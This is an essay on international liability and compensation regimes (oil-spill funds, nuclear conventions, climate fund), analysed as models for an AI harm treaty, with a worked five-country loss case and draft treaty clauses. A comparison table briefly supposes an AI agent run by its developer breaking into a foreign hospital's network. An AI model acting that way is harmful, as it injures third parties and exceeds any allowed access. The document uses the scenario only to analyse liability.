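1. The shipowner is liable without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. It ranges from 4.51 million Special Drawing Rights (about $6 million) to 89.77 million (about $126 million). Ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must be insured, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.
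2. If that is not enough, a fund raises the total to as much as 203 million Special Drawing Rights, or about $284 million.
3. Countries that want more protection can join a supplementary fund, which raises the total to 750 million, a little over $1 billion.

If valid claims exceed the limit, every claimant receives the same proportion. The fund also pays when the owner is not liable or cannot pay. It does not pay for damage from acts of war or when the claimant cannot show that the oil came from a ship. For environmental damage, it covers only lost profits and the reasonable cost of restoration.

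The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country:

company's contribution = total levy × (company's oil ÷ oil received by all contributors)

In November 2025, the fund's members decided to raise £8 million from companies that had together received 1.425 billion tonnes of oil. The money is for the fund's general expenses and smaller claims, while larger spills have separate levies. The charge is just over half a penny a tonne, so a refinery that received 10 million tonnes would pay about £56,000.

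This arrangement has done for some small states what the climate fund has not. In February 2024 an uninsured barge called *Gulfstream* sank off Tobago, and nobody has established who owned it. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records payments of almost 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (about US$6.5 million) by the end of 2025. After a tanker sank in the Philippines in 2023, the Funds received 40,842 claims, mostly from people in the fishing trade, and about 90% had led to a payment within three years. Tuvalu, Nauru, Fiji and the Marshall Islands are members but contributed nothing, because no company there received enough oil in 2024 to owe a contribution. In 1991 the island states asked for a similar arrangement for sea-level rise.

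Governments found this easier to accept than the island states' pool for several reasons. The spill had fouled a rich country's coast, and other coastal states could expect the same. Companies would pay instead of governments. Shipowners did not want to pay the whole cost, and under the 1971 treaty cargo owners paid part of it.

The oil funds have also been cheap, paying £823 million in compensation since 1978, not much more than governments pledged to the climate fund in three years. They show that states will accept a compulsory levy when losses are modest and have a ceiling, but they are weaker evidence about an industry that might cause losses a thousand times larger.

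At first, the limit on compensation for oil spills was often too low to cover the damage, according to IOPC Funds' history of the original fund, *The International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund, 1971* (2018). Governments raised the limit in steps, from 30 million Special Drawing Rights in 1978 to 203 million in 2003. Enforcement also has gaps. At the end of 2025, thirty members had not filed all their reports on oil received, and the Dominican Republic's were 26 years overdue. If a country falls two years behind, the fund withholds payments to its government after a spill but still pays its fishermen.

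Governments have been slow to copy the scheme even for other ships, which is a worse sign for AI. A treaty on spills of chemicals and other hazardous cargo, modelled on the oil regime and revised in 2010, is still not in force, though IOPC Funds expect it to be in 2027. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have been planning to join at the same time to share the costs more fairly. A country considering an AI levy would have the same reason to wait for its neighbours.

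Of the two main AI source states, the United States is only an observer in the oil fund, and China takes part only for Hong Kong. The fund can operate without them because it charges companies that receive oil, wherever the oil comes from. Saudi Arabia, one of the largest exporters, is also only an observer. This suggests that a group of countries could build an AI fund without American or Chinese consent by charging companies on their own territory that buy large amounts of AI services. Those buyers would bear the cost unless they could negotiate lower prices from the developers. In the oil fund, India receives 17% of the oil and so provides about that share of the general levy, far more than any European country. An AI fund built this way would avoid the veto, but some of the money would come from countries that had asked for compensation.

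### The nuclear conventions

European governments adopted the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 set similar rules for the rest of the world. Both make the operator of a reactor solely liable for an accident, without proof of fault, even if the builder's faulty valve caused it. The operator must carry insurance. Victims normally claim in the courts of the country where the accident happened, and those courts must treat foreigners and residents alike.

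Some European countries also belong to the Brussels convention, whose formula the island states borrowed in 1991. Under that convention, the operator, the operator's state and all the member states together now provide up to €1.5 billion for one accident, according to *Liability for Nuclear Damage* by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body.

The industry had its own reasons to want such a regime. The International Atomic Energy Agency explains that suppliers of fuel and equipment hesitated to sell to European power companies because an accident might leave them with unlimited claims, a worry their governments shared. Tran describes a similar reluctance among American firms before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. Governments accordingly wrote in the preamble to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's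 *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) that they aimed to compensate victims adequately without hindering the development of nuclear power. The regime compensated victims without requiring them to prove fault and limited what companies could lose.

AI developers have released powerful systems for years without any international limit on their liability, so a cap is worth less to them than it was to a reactor builder in 1960. That could change quickly if a court awarded billions for one incident or if insurers stopped covering AI. Either event would give the industry a reason to ask for a treaty and its home governments a reason to consider one.

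Under the current Paris Convention, if an accident in France contaminated farms in a country with no nuclear installations, the farmers could claim compensation even if their government had never joined. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the members' official commentary, justifies this by saying that such countries create no nuclear risk themselves and their people need protection from other countries' accidents. The same could be said of a country that develops no advanced AI. A separate worldwide convention of 1997 provided for an international fund of about 300 million Special Drawing Rights and reserved half of it for cross-border damage. More than 90% of the money would come from countries with nuclear power. They pay only after an accident, which probably made the fund easier to agree on.

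These conventions are seriously limited by their low compensation ceilings and incomplete membership. By late 2025, people evacuated after the Fukushima accident had received more than ¥11 trillion, or around $70 billion, and the three European layers together would cover only a few per cent of that. China, South Korea and Pakistan all have reactors but belong to none of the conventions. The United States stayed out of the Paris and Vienna conventions because it would have had to change its own liability law, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It joined the 1997 convention, which has a special provision to accommodate American law. An AI treaty that left American law largely alone would therefore stand a better chance than one that replaced it.

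### Which AI harm resembles which scheme

The following matches are inferences, and one AI model could cause several of these harms.

| AI harm | Nearest scheme | What could carry over | What would be missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent run by its developer breaks into a foreign hospital's network | Nuclear conventions | One company is liable without fault and must be insured | A licensing system that settles in advance who the operator is |
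| Someone modifies a freely available model, it does damage, and nobody can find who ran it | Oil-spill funds | A shared levy pays although the culprit is unknown | An agreed measure, like tonnes of oil, for dividing the levy |
| False information or biased decisions slowly harm a society | Climate fund | Countries receive help without proving exactly what caused the harm | Any right to the money |
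| A military AI system starts an exchange of fire | None | Little, since the oil and nuclear rules both exclude armed conflict | Everything except a claim against the state that used the system |

The prediction that negotiations would produce voluntary payments without liability looks soundest for slow harm. Slow harm shares several circumstances with climate change, and the oil and nuclear schemes only work when there is an incident with a clear date. The prediction is least secure for sudden failures of systems that developers run themselves, because governments could copy those two schemes and rich countries have reason to want a rule. Even so, oil and nuclear power got their treaties because a disaster or a shortage of suppliers made the existing law intolerable to influential people. A failure that injured only poor countries might not be enough to produce a treaty.

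### A failure that costs five countries $3 billion

In an invented case, a company in a rich source state runs an AI agent that processes payments for banks and customs offices in five poor countries. A faulty update causes the agent to delete transaction records, and trade stops for nine days. Together, the five countries lose $3 billion. They might claim against the source state for lack of due diligence, draw on an industry levy capped at $1 billion, roughly the oil scheme's maximum, or apply to a voluntary fund that treats them as the climate fund has treated Nepal. The climate fund set aside 0.46% of Nepal's estimated costs, including administration.

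| Country | Loss | Due diligence claim, if it succeeds in full | Capped levy | Voluntary fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1,200 million | $1,200 million | $400 million | $5.5 million |
| B | $800 million | $800 million | $267 million | $3.7 million |
| C | $500 million | $500 million | $167 million | $2.3 million |
| D | $300 million | $300 million | $100 million | $1.4 million |
| E | $200 million | $200 million | $67 million | $0.9 million |
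| Together | $3,000 million | $3,000 million | $1,000 million | $13.8 million |

To win, the five would first need a court with jurisdiction over the source state. They would then have to show that the government itself had been careless, for example because it required no testing of such updates or ignored a warning. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence includes assessing risks and, in some cases, notifying other states. That would help the five if the government had done neither. But the opinion concerned the environment, and it is unsettled how far the same duty covers damage done through software. If the source state had regulated the company properly, the five would get nothing from the state, however clear the company's records were.

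Under the levy, victims would have to prove only their losses and that the agent caused them. They would recover a third of those losses with a $1 billion cap, but less than a tenth with the oil fund's ordinary limit of $284 million. The size of the cap would therefore matter as much as paying without proof of fault. With the $1 billion cap, a developer that provided 40% of the levy would owe $400 million, and the source state's treasury would pay nothing.

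The voluntary fund would cover less than half a cent of each dollar lost. Nepal's ratio is low partly because the climate fund limits each request in its start-up phase to $20 million. If the five countries applied separately and each received the maximum, they would get $100 million, or 3.3% of their losses. The fund could also refuse their requests.

Leaving aside legal costs and delay, a claim for the whole $3 billion is worth more to the five than the levy only if its chance of success is better than one in three. It is worth more than the $13.8 million from the voluntary fund if the chance is better than about one in 217. A careful finance minister would therefore probably give up a doubtful lawsuit for the levy but should hesitate to give one up for the voluntary fund. Whether the minister has to choose depends on the wording of the agreement.

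### Three ways to word the agreement

Each of these clauses is invented, though each has a precedent.

| Clause | Possible wording | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No basis for liability | "Nothing in this arrangement provides a basis for liability or compensation." | The Paris exclusion clause of 2015 |
| Waiver | "A state that accepts payment releases the source state and the developer from all claims arising from the incident." | Canada's settlement with the Soviet Union in 1981 |
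| Preserved claims | "Nothing in this arrangement affects any rights that states have under international law." | Article XVIII of the Vienna nuclear convention |

Under the first clause, the five countries could take the $13.8 million and still sue. The International Court of Justice read the Paris version as limited to the article it mentions, and a court would probably read this clause the same way. The clause would mainly help the source state keep compensation off the agenda of later meetings.

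Lawyers for the next group of payers have presumably also read the Court's opinion and learned that denying liability does not remove it. They may therefore be less satisfied with the first clause than governments were in 2015, and may ask for a waiver. An AI negotiation would then differ from the climate one on the point that turned out well for climate victims, the absence of a waiver.

Waiving a claim can be fair if the payment is high enough. Canada gave up its claim over the satellite for about half of what it had asked. If the five countries thought they had a 5% chance of winning $3 billion, their claim would be worth $150 million, and they should not give it up for $13.8 million. They might do so anyway, because a government that cannot pay its customs officers may sign whatever brings money this month. They would therefore do better to settle the terms before any accident.

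The oil treaty contains something close to a waiver agreed in advance. Victims can sue the shipowner for pollution only under the treaty, and they normally cannot sue the crew, the pilot or the charterer. In return, they get compensation without having to prove fault, backed by an insurer and a fund. Anyone who intended the damage, or acted recklessly knowing that it would probably result, loses the treaty's protection. An AI treaty could contain the same exception, so that a developer who knowingly released a dangerous system would lose the cap on its liability.

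The third clause would let the five countries take the money and still sue, though a court would probably deduct what they had already received. Payers resisted such wording in Paris, and negotiators dropped it from the final text. The clause is less radical than that resistance suggests, because governments accepted similar wording in Article XVIII of the Vienna convention, which preserves "the rights, if any," that states have under general international law over nuclear damage. The words "if any" let a government sign without conceding that such rights exist.

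The five countries could also accept different terms for the company and its government. In return for the levy, they could release the developer up to the cap but keep whatever claim they have against the source state for failing to supervise it. The nuclear conventions make a roughly similar division. Among companies, only the operator is liable, and the Vienna text leaves claims between states unchanged. Developers would have good reason to support such a division, but their governments would have less, because they could still be sued over the remaining $2 billion even though they would pay nothing towards the levy.
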